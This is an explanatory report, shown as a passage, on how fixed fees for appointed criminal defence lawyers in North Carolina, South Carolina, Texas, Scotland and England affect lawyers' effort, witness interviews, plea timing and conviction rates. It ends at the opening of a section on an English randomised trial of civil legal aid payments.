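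Guilty pleas account for almost all of the extra convictions. The share of defendants sent to jail or prison rose from about one in eight before the change to more than one in six after it. The share of cases closed on the day the lawyer and client first met rose from about 12% to 16%. A lawyer who closes a case that quickly has almost no chance to find a witness or obtain a recording.

Male lawyers accounted for most of the change in effort. They reported 14% fewer hours and closed cases 34% sooner, while female lawyers changed very little. Incarceration rose by 42% for minority defendants and 33% for white defendants. These comparisons use smaller groups and are less certain than the overall results.

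Lee found no clear change in legal aid spending in the pilot counties, and estimated that these counties were locking up about 211 more people a year. That would cost about $0.6 million a year if each person spent a month in jail.

### How firm the North Carolina results are

Results in the pilot counties followed the same trend as those elsewhere until the fee change, then began to diverge. Lee found no significant change in the number of cases, the mix of charges or the share of defendants who hired their own lawyers. Lee excluded the roughly 10% of pilot cases in which lawyers had used the exceptional-case clause to get hourly pay. Excluding heavy cases from the pilot counties alone would lower their average hours even if no lawyer had changed anything, but the results were similar when Lee included those cases.

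The usual statistical methods can make results from only six counties look more certain than they are. To check how easily chance could produce changes as large as the real ones, Lee ran a placebo test 1,000 times, each time picking six of the 80 counties at random and estimating the "effect" as if they had switched to fixed fees. The real changes in incarceration and in convictions on the most serious charge were larger than at least 95% of the placebo estimates, and every other result was larger than at least 90%.

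The test makes chance an unlikely explanation, but it does not rule out a local change at about the same time. If a tougher prosecutor had taken office in one of the larger pilot counties in 2017, convictions and jail terms would have risen there whatever lawyers earned. Lee could have tested for this by leaving out one pilot county at a time, but does not report doing so. Lee also does not report how the conviction rate changed for people who hired their own lawyers, though the court data include them. If their rate rose just as much in the pilot counties, the fee could hardly be the cause. However, a new prosecutor would not so easily explain why male lawyers closed cases much faster and female lawyers did not.

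The study is still a working paper, dated December 2021. Lee has since retitled it *Compensation and Incentives in Public Defense* and is preparing a new draft. The new abstract gives the same main figures.

### What lawyers and courts reported

In early 2018, less than a year into the trial, officials surveyed lawyers in the pilot counties, and 70 replied. About 54% thought the fees affected the quality of representation, and the same share said they were less willing to take appointed cases. The answers varied a great deal between counties, roughly in line with what the fee had done to lawyers' pay:

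| County | Average payment before the trial | Change with the $185 fee | Lawyers who saw an effect on quality | Lawyers less willing to take cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lincoln | $152.55 | +21% | 0% | 37.5% |
| Davidson | $168.37 | +10% | 43% | 38% |
| Burke | $191.60 | −3% | 44% | 11% |
| Iredell | $195.51 | −5% | 71% | 57% |
| Watauga | $214.95 | −14% | 50% | 82% |
| Macon | $258.66 | −28% | 100% | 100% |

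The payments are for non-traffic misdemeanours, and each county had between 9 and 14 replies, so small differences mean little. But if a fixed fee reduces effort regardless of its size, as Lee's model implies, lawyers in Lincoln should have seen a problem too. Perhaps the amount matters more than it does in the model, or perhaps lawyers who had lost money were more willing to complain. Lee's results combine all six counties, so we can't tell from them whether clients in Lincoln did better than clients in Macon.

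According to the North Carolina Office of Indigent Defense Services, many lawyers commented that they felt pressure to spend less time on cases and had seen other lawyers cutting corners. They mentioned fewer visits to clients in jail, fewer requests to postpone hearings and less preparation for trial. Some judges and clerks were happier because cases seemed to be finishing faster, partly due to fewer postponements. Some respondents said prosecutors had learned to exploit the fee by making defence lawyers wait.

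In Macon County, lawyers began leaving the appointment list as soon as the fixed-fee pilot started. By December 2017 no lawyers were left to represent parents in child welfare cases, and the state had to bring back hourly pay for that work. The district attorney reported that most of the experienced criminal lawyers had left too. Their replacements travelled in from other counties and often had not seen their clients before court. She said her prosecutors were having to take steps to protect defendants from harm.

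The North Carolina General Assembly's *S99* (2018) let counties apply to leave the fixed-fee program, and Macon and Watauga returned to hourly pay in early 2019. The local news report *Macon wants out of flat fee defense program* gives the counties' small size as one reason the fees had not worked there. A lawyer with only a few cases a year can't count on quick cases to make up for long ones. Lee's equation, as written, keeps both counties in the fixed-fee group until the end of 2019. This probably makes the estimated effects slightly too small, though neither county had many cases.

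The other four counties have kept the fees. The North Carolina Office of Indigent Defense Services lists them in *IDS-Approved Exceptions to the New Variable Hourly Rates* (2025). It reissued its guidance for lawyers, the *Uniform Fee Schedule*, in May 2026.

### Why the two states' results differ

Reported hours fell by 48% in South Carolina with no measurable harm to clients, and by only 11% in North Carolina with a sharp rise in jail and prison terms. One possible reason is that the reports were wrong in opposite directions. Suppose two lawyers each work ten hours on a typical case under hourly pay and eight under a fixed fee. One used to pad the bill and the other used to claim too little:

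| | Hours reported, hourly pay | Hours reported, fixed fee | Fall in reported hours | Fall in hours worked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lawyer who padded | 15 | 8 | 47% | 20% |
| Lawyer who claimed too little | 9 | 8 | 11% | 20% |

Both cut their work by a fifth, but their reports look like those from South Carolina and North Carolina. There is some evidence that North Carolina's lawyers did claim too little. In a 2019 state survey that Lee cites, 46% said they claimed fewer hours than they had worked on some of their cases each month. Judges could cut a claim in open court, which lawyers found humiliating. After the switch to fixed fees, lawyers were 19 percentage points less likely to report a whole number of hours. Lee takes this as a sign that their reports may have become more accurate. If so, their real hours fell by more than 11%.

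Evidence of padding in South Carolina is weaker. Lawyers had a reason to pad, but officials reviewed their claims, and the fall in court time suggests that lawyers cut at least some work they had actually been doing. Fixed-fee lawyers there may also have stopped keeping proper records, which would exaggerate the fall. Without an independent record of the work, nobody can say which state's lawyers cut back more.

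The cases were also very different. At North Carolina's rate of $55 an hour, the average misdemeanour payment covered a little over three hours, so an 11% cut is about 20 minutes. It seems unlikely that 20 minutes less reading would send so many more people to jail. The 27 days may matter more. Agan, Freedman and Owens (2017) note in *Is Your Lawyer a Lemon?* that delay can help defendants, because the prosecutor may offer a better deal or lose a witness. About half of the misdemeanour cases in the pilot counties had been ending in dismissal. A lawyer who takes a plea at the first meeting gives up that chance and saves very little time.

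Most of South Carolina's cases were felonies, and lawyers reported many more hours on them. If they did the most useful work first, the last few hours may have added little. The private lawyers' cases did not clearly speed up either. Their average length fell from 384 days for people arrested in 2012 to 362 for those arrested in 2013, while the public defenders' average fell further, from 343 days to 299. The private lawyers' figures include privately paid cases too, but they show no sign of the rush to finish that Lee found.

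South Carolina's one-year contracts may also have protected clients, because officials could choose better lawyers and drop poor ones. North Carolina kept its existing appointment lists and strict rotation. The difference in fees is a less convincing explanation. South Carolina paid about an eighth more per case than before, and North Carolina paid about the same. But South Carolina's lawyers did not have to do extra work to get the extra money.

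North Carolina's results deserve more weight on whether clients were harmed. Lee could identify the legal aid cases and follow them in 80 counties, while Schwall had about 8,200 cases from ten counties and could not separate legal aid clients from people who had hired their own lawyers. The two sets of results may not conflict. Guilty pleas rose by 4.7 points in North Carolina, and a rise of that size in South Carolina would still be within the margin of error if half of the private lawyers' clients in Schwall's data were paying for themselves.

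### The same lawyer with two kinds of client

Clients can do worse under a fixed fee because lawyers work less, or because better lawyers stop taking the cases. There was some sign of the second problem in North Carolina, where lawyers with steady private work became 9 percentage points more likely to leave the appointment lists. But Lee found no significant change in the number of lawyers or their average experience, and the results held among lawyers who took cases regularly both before and after the switch.

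Agan and colleagues studied records of 64,209 felony charges from 2005 to 2013 in Bexar County, Texas, which includes San Antonio. About two thirds of the lawyers took both assigned cases, where the court appoints and pays the lawyer, and private ones, so the researchers could compare the same lawyer's work for different clients in the same year. The conviction rate was 18.3 percentage points higher in assigned cases. Differences between the cases and defendants explained 44% of this gap. When the researchers also limited the comparison to cases handled by the same lawyer in the same year, 46% of the gap remained, or about 8 points. The gap in incarceration fell from 18.4 points to 8.6.

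The same lawyers closed assigned cases about 12.5% sooner than similar private ones. In a 2010 survey, lawyers who gave figures for both said they spent an average of 16.3 hours on an assigned felony and 26.7 on a private one. They filed pretrial motions in 61% of assigned cases and 70% of private ones. Only 93 lawyers answered the survey, but they had little reason to invent a difference that made them look bad. In the published version of the study, Agan, Freedman and Owens (2021) conclude that the worse results do not come mainly from weaker lawyers choosing assigned work, and that reforms should address lawyers' incentives.

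This is good evidence that lawyers put less work into some clients' cases than others, but it doesn't isolate the effect of a fixed fee, because private defence lawyers in San Antonio often charge fixed fees too. One firm quoted $1,000 to $4,000 for a minor drug charge, while a lawyer on an assigned case could receive $500 for a guilty plea. At the usual private rate of $200 an hour, the firm's fee would cover 5 to 20 hours of work and the assigned lawyer's fee two and a half. Private clients also choose their lawyers and can switch to another.

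The clients may also differ in ways that the records miss. When Agan and colleagues compared cases in which the same defendant had an assigned lawyer once and a private one another time, most of the gap in convictions disappeared, but gaps in incarceration, fines and sentence length remained. They give this comparison little weight because someone who can suddenly afford a lawyer has probably had other changes in their life. That concern is fair, but the main comparison has a similar problem, since people who can afford a lawyer differ from people who can't. The researchers tried to address this by using the recession's uneven effects on local industries to predict who would need an assigned lawyer. The estimated gaps became larger but less precise.

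In July 2009, Bexar County extended its fixed fee for plea deals in assigned cases to cover dismissals. Before then, lawyers usually had to bill by the hour, with a judge's approval, when a case was dismissed. After the change, guilty pleas became less common in assigned cases, relative to the same lawyers' private cases. Lawyers more often obtained deferred adjudication, in which the court dismisses the case if the defendant stays out of trouble for a set period. Pleas of "no contest", which also lead to conviction, did not change much, and neither did outright dismissals. The researchers call this evidence suggestive.

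More use of fixed fees therefore went with fewer guilty pleas in Texas, the opposite of what happened in North Carolina. The difference may lie in which event triggers payment. Bexar County had paid lawyers quickly and reliably for a plea but not for a dismissal, and the change removed that advantage. North Carolina's lawyers had been paid by the hour, so the new fee ended their extra pay for extra work. It paid the same for a dismissal as for a plea, although a plea usually took less work.

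## Scotland's fixed payments and what lawyers stopped doing

Researchers in Scotland asked lawyers, and the prosecutors who dealt with them in court, which tasks the lawyers had dropped under a fixed fee. Most of the lawyers said they had cut back on interviewing witnesses. Court records for the same years show that cases ended later than before, which surprised the officials who had designed the fee.

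### A new fee and a spending cut

In Scotland, criminal cases without a jury are called summary cases. Most of those with legal aid go to a sheriff court, where a professional judge, the sheriff, hears them. Solicitors were paid by the hour for this work until 1 April 1999, when they began to receive a fixed £500 for everything they did from the client's not guilty plea through the first half hour of the trial. A longer trial added £100 for the first day and £200 for the second. In the district courts, where most judges were volunteers without legal training, solicitors received £300 on similar terms.

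To save money, ministers first proposed fees that implied a 25% cut in spending on summary cases, and after consultation they settled on fees that implied about 21%. The average payment had stayed roughly the same in North Carolina, but Scotland changed both how solicitors were paid and how much. A Scottish solicitor who did less work after 1999 may have been reacting to lower pay, to the end of extra pay for extra work, or to both, and the solicitors themselves blamed both.

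### How the researchers studied it

The Scottish Executive (now the Scottish Government) commissioned two academics at the University of Strathclyde to study the change. *When paying the piper gets the 'wrong' tune* (Tata and Stephen, 2007) describes the methods and main results. The researchers obtained payment records from the Scottish Legal Aid Board (SLAB) and prosecution records for 1991 to 2003, which showed the stage at which cases ended in all 49 sheriff courts. They also sent a questionnaire to 300 defence solicitors chosen at random from SLAB's register. Ninety-two replied, and 62 of those gave telephone interviews. The researchers also interviewed 17 prosecutors and 13 senior figures from SLAB, the prosecution service and other bodies.

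The interviews took place about five years after the fee changed, so the answers depend on memory. The researchers did not interview clients. An advisory group that included SLAB, the prosecution service and solicitors' representatives had decided that clients could not tell what difference the fee had made. The group was probably right. Two other studies of Scottish clients from the same period found that many had trouble explaining the charges against them. Clients generally trusted their solicitor's advice and felt able to judge only things like whether the solicitor listened and kept them informed.

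The fee changed across Scotland on the same day, so no sheriff court stayed on hourly pay for comparison. Although Tata and Stephen describe their analysis of the court records as difference-in-differences, in effect they compared each court with its own past. This leaves more room for other explanations than Lee's comparison of counties in North Carolina. They looked for other changes that might have affected when cases ended, including human rights challenges, the wider use of fines issued by prosecutors, and shifts in the mix of cases. The only one that seemed to have had a major effect came in 1996, when it became compulsory to hold an intermediate diet, a hearing between the first plea and the trial to check that both sides are ready. Tata and Stephen estimated the effect of this change separately from that of the fee.

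### Fewer interviews with witnesses

At that time Scottish prosecutors had no formal system for showing the defence their evidence before a trial. They supplied a list of witnesses, and the defence solicitor normally arranged to interview them. The solicitor used these interviews, called precognitions, to judge how strong the prosecution's case was and whether to advise the client to plead guilty.

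Solicitors often hired agents to do the interviews. Under hourly pay, solicitors could claim £21 an hour from SLAB for this precognition work, while agents charged about £8. Ten hours of an agent's time therefore made the solicitor a profit of about £130, whether or not the case needed the work. Tata and Stephen accept that this was open to abuse but, based on what solicitors told them, think only a small minority took advantage. Under the fixed fee, the same ten hours cost the solicitor about £80. Hiring an investigator similarly reduces a lawyer's pay in many California counties.

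In the telephone survey, 61% of solicitors said the fixed fee had led them to use precognitions less, 35% said it had made no difference, and one solicitor reported using them more. Another said they had used precognition agents for their first four fixed-fee cases, received four bills and then stopped. Several interviewees described firms that had stopped taking precognitions altogether. One had heard of firms that applied for legal aid and then left the file untouched until the intermediate diet. A prosecutor said solicitors were keeping the whole £500 and spending none of it on precognitions.

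These figures measure how many solicitors reported a change, so they don't show how many interviews were dropped. A solicitor who reported "less" might have dropped one interview in ten or nine in ten, and nobody had an independent count. But the prosecutors' accounts support the solicitors' own, and prosecutors had no obvious reason to argue for higher defence fees.

Many solicitors asked the prosecution for a summary of the evidence instead. Prosecutors did not have to provide one, and when they did, they relied heavily on police reports. A solicitor who reads such a summary learns what the police expect the witnesses to say. An interview might show that a witness was less certain than the report implied, or had seen only part of the incident. A guilty plea based on the summary alone can therefore hide the fact that the solicitor's work was not thorough enough.

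Some solicitors thought the summaries were good enough. *In the Interests of Clients or Commerce?* (Tata, 2007), a further account of the same research, reports that many solicitors said clients had lost nothing, because solicitors had interviewed witnesses far too readily under hourly pay. One said that speaking to the prosecutor had simply replaced the precognition.

Clients also saw less of their solicitors. One solicitor said that a person whose life might be ruined by a jail sentence deserved half an hour but was "going to get 3 minutes of my time". Another said a typical case involved two meetings and little other contact.

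### What solicitors said about themselves and about others

The survey asked about each solicitor's own work and about other solicitors' work. The answers were very different for some questions:

| Effect of the fixed fee | Reported in own work | Reported in other solicitors' work |
|---|---|---|
| Less use of precognitions | 61% | 62% |
| Less contact with clients | 31% | 53% |
| Different advice on how to plead | 10% | 36% |

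Solicitors were over three times as likely to say that other solicitors had changed their advice on pleas as to say that they had changed their own. They could fairly easily admit to taking fewer precognitions (pre-trial witness interviews), because the Scottish Legal Aid Board (SLAB) itself thought many of them unnecessary. It was much harder to admit that money had affected their advice to a client, and Tata and Stephen were surprised that any solicitors did.

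If one in ten solicitors had changed their advice, many of their colleagues could have noticed and reported it, so the gap could exist even if everyone answered honestly. A third of those surveyed said they did not know what other solicitors were advising, and some of the rest may have been repeating rumours. The true figure for changed advice is probably above 10%, but the survey doesn't show by how much.

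Solicitors' interests can bias their answers in either direction, because describing poor service might help them win higher fees but also damages the profession's reputation. Tata and Stephen note that lawyers' organisations usually respond to this conflict by warning that the next cut will harm clients while insisting that quality has survived the previous ones. Governments can then dismiss the earlier warnings as false alarms.

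### More cases, and more claims

Firms made up for lower fees by taking more cases. *Fixed payments* (Tata and Stephen, 2006) reports that the average firm's summary legal aid cases rose 38%, from 76 in the last year of hourly pay to 105 in 2001–02. Average income from this work rose 37%, from £42,572 to £58,269. Firms that specialised in criminal defence lost income at first but had recovered by 2001–02.

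Part of the growth in cases per firm came from a fall in the number of firms, from 749 to 660. Multiplying the number of firms by cases per firm gives a rise of about 22% in total legally aided cases. Prosecutions did not grow nearly as fast, so the number of legally aided cases per 100 sheriff court prosecutions rose from 44 to 53. Tata and Stephen suspect that billing was part of the reason. A solicitor paid by the hour might have included a minor related matter in the bill for the main case, but under the fixed fee a separate application could bring in a second payment. The rise in cases per firm therefore overstates the extra work, though by how much is unclear.

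Specialist firms also became more careful to claim for initial advice, which SLAB paid for separately. Solicitors in England had done the same after 1993. Welsh (2017) reports in *The effects of changes to legal aid on lawyers' professional identity* that a 2008 paper by Stephen, Fazio and Tata on the Scottish fee similarly concluded that solicitors spent less on work the fixed fee covered and did more of the work that earned separate payments.

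The average payment per case fell, as ministers had intended, but solicitors received more in total for cases granted legal aid in 2001–02 than for those granted it in 1997–98. Many interviewees said that larger caseloads had left less time for each client. Solicitors earned £500 for another case but nothing for another interview, so they had a strong reason to use spare time to take another case.

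### When cases ended

A Scottish summary case can end at the first hearing (the "pleading diet"), at the intermediate diet, on the day of the trial before anyone gives evidence, or after evidence has begun. Tata and Stephen estimated the share that ended at each stage, allowing for lasting differences between courts:

| Period | First hearing | Intermediate diet | Day of trial, before evidence | After evidence began |
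|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hourly pay, intermediate diet optional | 63.4% | 4.2% | 21.2% | 11.4% |
| Hourly pay, intermediate diet compulsory | 59.7% | 12.6% | 17.1% | 10.6% |
| Fixed fee, 1999–2003 | 56.9% | 16.2% | 18.2% | 8.7% |

After the fee changed, the share of cases ending at the intermediate diet rose by 3.65 percentage points, a 29% increase. Making the hearing compulsory had raised the share by more than 8 points, over twice as much as the fee did.

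More cases ended at the intermediate diet under the fixed fee, but most of the increase seems to have come from cases that would otherwise have ended at the first hearing. SLAB officials had hoped it would come from cases that would otherwise have settled on the day of the trial. Endings at the first hearing fell by 2.83 points, which is 78% of the increase at the intermediate diet. Tata and Stephen conclude that the fixed fee delayed more cases than it brought forward.

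The 78% figure assumes that every case that no longer ended at the first hearing ended at the intermediate diet instead. But endings on the day of the trial also rose, by about one point. If those cases also came from the first hearing, then cases moving from the first hearing would account for just under half of the increase at the intermediate diet. The overall conclusion still holds. Endings after evidence began fell by only 1.91 points, so the shift towards later stages was larger than the shift towards earlier ones.

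Some of the fall in the share of cases ending at the first hearing may have had nothing to do with the fee. The share was already lower after 1996 than before, and its further fall did not become statistically significant until 2000–01. The records show when cases ended but not how, so they mix guilty pleas with cases that prosecutors dropped and acquittals at trial. The evidence connecting the shift to guilty pleas comes mainly from the interviews.

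### Why guilty pleas came later

The event that triggers the fee explains much of the delay. A client who pleaded guilty at the first hearing could not get full legal aid. One solicitor told the researchers that a lawyer would probably earn £25 at most for a guilty plea at that hearing by a client in custody, while a not guilty plea immediately secured £500.

Legal aid already required a not guilty plea before the fixed fee was introduced. Under hourly pay, a solicitor who entered that plea and then did two hours' work received two hours' pay. After 1999 the solicitor received a fixed £500 for the same work. The most profitable cases were those in which the client pleaded not guilty, the solicitor did very little, and the client changed the plea a few weeks later.

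Once a solicitor had secured the fixed fee, preparing for the trial, waiting at court and conducting the first half hour of the trial earned nothing more, and the rest of the first day earned only £100. One defence solicitor said that the most economical approach was to plead everybody not guilty, obtain legal aid, and then plead them all guilty at the intermediate diet.

Less preparation also made early guilty pleas harder to obtain. Clients who had been drunk or on drugs sometimes gave an account that the evidence contradicted. A solicitor who had the witnesses' accounts could put them to the client, who might then agree to plead guilty, but a solicitor without them had little basis for challenging the client's story. Prosecutors described solicitors who declared themselves fully prepared at the intermediate diet and then asked to see the witness statements on the morning of the trial.

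Two effects that critics suspect, less checking and earlier pleas, therefore worked against each other in Scotland. Tata and Stephen conclude that cases tend to settle earlier when lawyers are more involved, although governments had often blamed lawyers for prolonging cases.

Pleading guilty later did not necessarily harm the client. Someone in custody could often get out straight away by pleading not guilty if the prosecutor did not oppose bail, and waiting gave the prosecution's case time to collapse. Research on similar cases had found no systematic difference in sentences between people who pleaded guilty early and people found guilty after a trial, even though many clients expected an early plea to help them. This suggests that a few weeks' delay made little difference to their sentences.

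The fall in trials is more worrying. The share of cases reaching the evidence stage fell by almost a fifth, from 10.6% to 8.7%. Some clients may have been better off avoiding a trial they would have lost. But one solicitor said going to trial had no financial benefit even when it had a legal one. If the solicitor had not interviewed the witnesses, neither solicitor nor client could judge well which cases were worth fighting.

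### Was the dropped work necessary?

SLAB officials thought solicitors had been doing too much under hourly pay. One said precognitions were often pointless because "there's either evidence or there's not". Another distinguished work that moved a case forward from "client care", such as some prison visits, which solicitors could reasonably limit once they bore the cost. SLAB trusted solicitors to judge which cases needed more work.

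Before fixed payments, solicitors made a profit on every hour worked by the agents who interviewed witnesses for them, and several admitted that they had witnesses interviewed in cases that did not need it. If they now did so only where it mattered, the public would save money and clients would lose nothing.

A solicitor often has to investigate a case to find out whether it needs investigating. One told the researchers that someone who doesn't know what a case involves doesn't know what to look at. A summary that makes the evidence look overwhelming may be accurate, or it may omit a weakness that a witness would have revealed. An AI agent has the same problem when it uses its confidence in an answer to decide whether to verify it. Some firms reportedly gave up precognitions altogether, which would mean they weren't choosing which cases needed them.

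A good test would have been to interview the witnesses in a random sample of cases where solicitors had skipped this step, and count how often the results changed the advice. Tata and Stephen had only opinions, which mostly pointed to harm. Two thirds of the defence solicitors thought defence work had become less effective, and a quarter thought little had changed. Most of the prosecutors also saw some decline. Their view carries extra weight because a weaker defence makes their job easier, so they had little reason to complain about one.

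Some interviewees on both sides believed that more innocent people must have been convicted. Tata and Stephen say their research can neither confirm nor rule this out. The prosecution records did not show who had been convicted, let alone who was innocent. The Scottish study gives good evidence that solicitors checked less, but only weak evidence about how this affected verdicts.

### Choices that lawyers can justify either way

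Tata doubts that anyone can draw a firm line between necessary and unnecessary work. He explains the solicitors' behaviour through "ethical indeterminacy", an idea from an earlier study of Scottish public defenders by Goriely and colleagues. When lawyers can defend either of two courses of action as good for the client, they tend to favour the one that also suits them. Few solicitors would knowingly sacrifice a client's interests for £100. But if the arguments for and against interviewing a witness are evenly balanced, money can tip the decision without the solicitor feeling that they have done wrong.

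Lawyers can use several ideas of good work to justify their choices. Tata describes one that stresses technical skill, another efficiency, and others resistance to the state, social change or the client's own concerns. Two solicitors can therefore disagree about whether to interview witnesses and both believe they are acting in the client's interests. One who sees the job as testing the prosecution's case at every point will want to do the interviews, while one who values efficiency can say that they only delay matters because most clients plead guilty in the end.

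In Lee's model, the lawyer knows how much an extra hour would help the client and weighs that against the money. In Tata's account, the money can affect the lawyer's view of what would help, so even a lawyer who cares a great deal about clients might cut back and sincerely deny that the fee influenced the decision. Professional commitment would then protect clients less than Lee's model implies, particularly where the lawyer never learns what an interview would have revealed.

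The survey fits this idea fairly well. Solicitors reported the largest change in precognitions, where they could argue either way, and the smallest in advice on pleas, where their duty to the client is clearest. But they would have given the same answers if they had been more embarrassed to admit changing their advice on pleas. The idea is also hard to test, because almost any change in behaviour can be taken as a sign that the right course was unclear. Researchers could test it more convincingly by first asking lawyers which decisions are finely balanced and then changing the fee.

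### Paying as much for an early plea

On 30 June 2008 Scotland changed the conditions for payment. Solicitors could now earn a £515 fee for a sheriff court case that ended before trial, including one that ended with a guilty plea at the first hearing. An official committee had argued that legal aid encouraged late guilty pleas and that defence solicitors got information about the evidence too late. In October 2007, prosecutors had already begun giving the defence a summary of the evidence before the first hearing in every summary case.

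The Scottish Government's *Evaluation of the Reforms to Summary Criminal Legal Assistance and Disclosure*, by a team led by the Scottish Centre for Social Research, assessed both changes. Among people who appeared from custody, the share pleading guilty at the first hearing rose from 23% before the reforms to 44% by June 2010. The share of all cases in which the accused offered to plead guilty at some point barely changed, from 61% to 60%. The reforms seem to have changed when people pleaded guilty far more than whether they did.

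Together with the results from 1999, this is good evidence that the payment trigger matters. In 1999 the fee made an early plea much less profitable than a later one, and fewer cases ended at the first hearing. In 2008 that disadvantage largely disappeared, and early pleas rose. An unrelated change could easily have coincided with one of the reforms, but two such changes would be needed to explain both results. The main complication is the earlier summaries of evidence, which gave solicitors something to show their clients. Over 70% of the solicitors surveyed found them helpful when advising on a plea, and many thought that the money and the summaries had worked together.

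The researchers surveyed 202 defence solicitors, 29% of those they approached. The Scottish Government reports that 38% said they had become more likely to advise an early guilty plea, and 57% said other solicitors had. One solicitor called the new fee for an early plea "Manna from Heaven" because it paid very well for straightforward work. Thirty-eight percent thought the system had become less fair to the accused, 23% thought it had become fairer, and 39% saw no change.

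After 2008, 60% of solicitors reported no change in contact with clients, 24% reported a decrease and 16% an increase. Some of those who saw clients less often said that the summary had made meetings more focused. But solicitors were still complaining about the fixed fee nine years or more after it began. One described telling clients bluntly that he or she would not go to Skye to see a witness. Some now relied on only the summary and the police report in cases where they would once have interviewed witnesses.

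The stable overall rate of guilty pleas is mildly reassuring, because it should have risen if the new fee had pushed many innocent people into pleading guilty. But the mix of cases changed a great deal in the same years. The police began to deal with more minor offences themselves, and new sheriff court cases fell from 97,456 in 2007–08 to 78,936 in 2010–11. The remaining cases were more serious on average. If people facing serious charges were less likely to plead guilty, the change in mix could have hidden a rise in guilty pleas among comparable cases.

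The reforms did not make the courts faster either. The share of cases finished within 20 weeks fell from 82% to 71%, probably in part because of the more serious cases. The initial surge in early pleas also began to fade. The average cost of a case, excluding the cost of sentences, hardly changed. Ending cases earlier saved money, but cases that got past the intermediate diet were more likely to go to trial and to be adjourned.

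### Solicitors in English magistrates' courts

Welsh studied more closely how solicitors in England's magistrates' courts think about such fees. The English scheme still used stepped fees, so it was less rigid than Scotland's. Welsh, who had worked as a defence solicitor for ten years, spent the equivalent of 20 days watching hearings in south-east England in 2012 and 2013. She then interviewed 12 defence lawyers and seven prosecutors, all of whom she had worked alongside.

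Most of the defence lawyers who discussed the level of pay accepted fixed fees in principle, because easy cases made up for hard ones. Most of the defence lawyers also acknowledged that the fees gave them a reason to be less thorough. One said that at some point in a case, a lawyer running a business had to think "enough's enough". Another used to assure clients that they would get the same service on legal aid as if they paid privately, but could no longer say so. Three insisted that the fees did not affect their own work. The others who saw a problem mostly spoke in general terms, much as the Scottish solicitors had.

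Welsh could not detect any effect of the fixed fees by watching in court, so this part of her study relies only on the interviews. There may have been little effect to detect, but she would also have seen none if lawyers were cutting work in the office rather than in the courtroom. An experienced solicitor cannot tell from watching a colleague ask for a lighter sentence whether that colleague looked at the video of the arrest.

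The interviews also show that pay was not the only influence on solicitors. England had brought back a means test for legal aid in 2006, and solicitors often had to represent clients before they knew whether anyone would pay. Several said they did this daily or "all the time". Their reasons included loyalty to clients, good relations with the court, and fear that another firm would take the client. That fear is commercial, but it gives solicitors much more reason to turn up and keep clients happy than to do checks that clients never hear about.

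Welsh's sample was small and local, and she warns that interviewees may have been justifying their behaviour after the event. They were probably more candid because she knew them, but she may also have been more sympathetic to their complaints about pay. The Ministry of Justice has since said in *Criminal Legal Aid* (2025) that it would raise all magistrates' court fees in England by 10%, which leaves the basic incentive in place.

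### Scotland's changes in 2026

Scotland raised its core fixed payment by 13% on 1 September 2026, from £572 to £646.36, as the Scottish Government had set out in *Legal aid fees and fixed payments to rise 13%*. The Law Society of Scotland welcomed the increase in *13 legal aid fee rise a lifeline for access to justice* and said that inadequate fees were driving solicitors out of legal aid. Better pay may keep some of them, but a solicitor on the fixed payment still earns nothing more for an extra interview.

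SLAB's *Summary Criminal Legal Assistance* describes a larger change that takes effect on 14 December 2026. Solicitors will be able to apply for legal aid as soon as the client has received the charges, instead of waiting until after the first hearing. If SLAB grants it, they will receive the full fixed payment however the client pleads. For clients who come to court from custody, legal aid will be automatic, and the solicitor can earn the full payment if the case ends with a guilty plea.

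The government wants to simplify the system and encourage early resolution, according to the Scottish Parliament's *Note by the Clerk on affirmative instruments* (2026). The government's consultation drew 56 responses. On automatic legal aid for guilty pleas, 38% were in favour, 11% were against and the rest had no view. The government identified no negative impacts in its assessments.

The new rules remove what is left of the old reason to plead not guilty just to secure the fee. Solicitors can also now be paid for preparing a case before the first hearing, which they had wanted since at least the time of Tata and Stephen's interviews, but the rules don't require any preparation. A guilty plea at the first hearing is now the quickest way to earn the full payment in almost any summary case, and at that point the solicitor usually knows least about the evidence.

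How much this matters will depend partly on what prosecutors hand over. Scotland is also extending a programme called Summary Case Management, in which sheriffs manage cases more actively and prosecutors share evidence sooner. During the pilot, according to STV News' *Plans to reduce witness numbers in court 'will improve policing'*, the defence was supposed to have access to key evidence before the first hearing in all domestic abuse cases. In other cases, solicitors could ask for specific material if it might affect the plea. Having the recordings and statements would be much better for a solicitor than relying on a summary, although someone would still have to read and watch them.

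Police Professional's *100,000 fewer officers called to court under Scottish justice reforms* (2026) reports that the programme has greatly reduced the numbers of trials scheduled and officers called to give evidence. Most of those trials would probably never have gone ahead. McGovern, a defence solicitor, writes in *The success of the Summary Case Management Pilot* that 91% of summary cases ended in the previous year without any evidence at a trial. Tata and Stephen found almost exactly the same share in the sheriff courts under the first fixed fee. Such figures can show whether cases end sooner, but not whether a solicitor watched the recording before advising a guilty plea, and the solicitor will receive £646.36 either way.

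## A randomised trial of payment methods in English civil legal aid

In the Carolinas and Scotland, officials decided where and when the fee would change, so something else could have changed at the same time. The Legal Aid Board, which ran legal aid in England and Wales, avoided this problem in a trial from 1997 to 1999. It randomly assigned solicitors' firms to different forms of pay, and researchers measured the quality of the firms' work.

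The trial, called the Block Contracting Pilot, covered advice on civil problems such as debt, housing, employment and welfare benefits, but not family disputes, criminal cases or the conduct of court cases. The Board was about to start awarding contracts for this work and wanted to know how the form of payment would affect it. One option was competitive tendering, in which firms bid against each other on price. *Quality and Cost* (Moorhead, Sherr and colleagues, 2001) reports the full results, and *Contesting Professionalism* (Moorhead, Sherr and Paterson, 2003) uses them to compare solicitors with advisers who were not lawyers.

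### Three ways to pay a firm

The 100 solicitors' organisations in the study came from the Liverpool, Leeds, Nottingham and London regions. All but two were private firms. The trial also included 43 non-profit advice agencies, staffed almost entirely by people without a legal qualification, but the Board did not assign these at random. The four arrangements were:

| Group | Payment | What the payer required | Effect of an extra hour on a case |
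|---|---|---|---|
| Hourly firms | By the hour | Staying within limits on time per case | More pay, up to the limit |
| No-target firms | Fixed yearly sum | No set number of cases or hours | No more pay |
| Target firms | Fixed yearly sum | Opening a minimum number of cases | No more pay |
| Agencies | Yearly sum per caseworker | 1,100 hours of casework | Counted towards the required hours |

The hourly firms worked much as they had before the trial and served as the control group. According to an announcement in the Law Society Gazette, the Board would not judge no-target firms by how much they did, as long as they acted in good faith. Target firms could decide how much to do on each case and which types of case to take.

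The target firms' payment method was the closest to a fixed fee per case. If a firm agreed to open 200 cases for £20,000, it received £100 a case however long each one took. It received nothing for a 201st case, whereas a Scottish solicitor received another £500 for each extra case. A target firm therefore had a financial reason to reach its target with as little work as possible, but none to open more cases after that.

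### Four measures of quality

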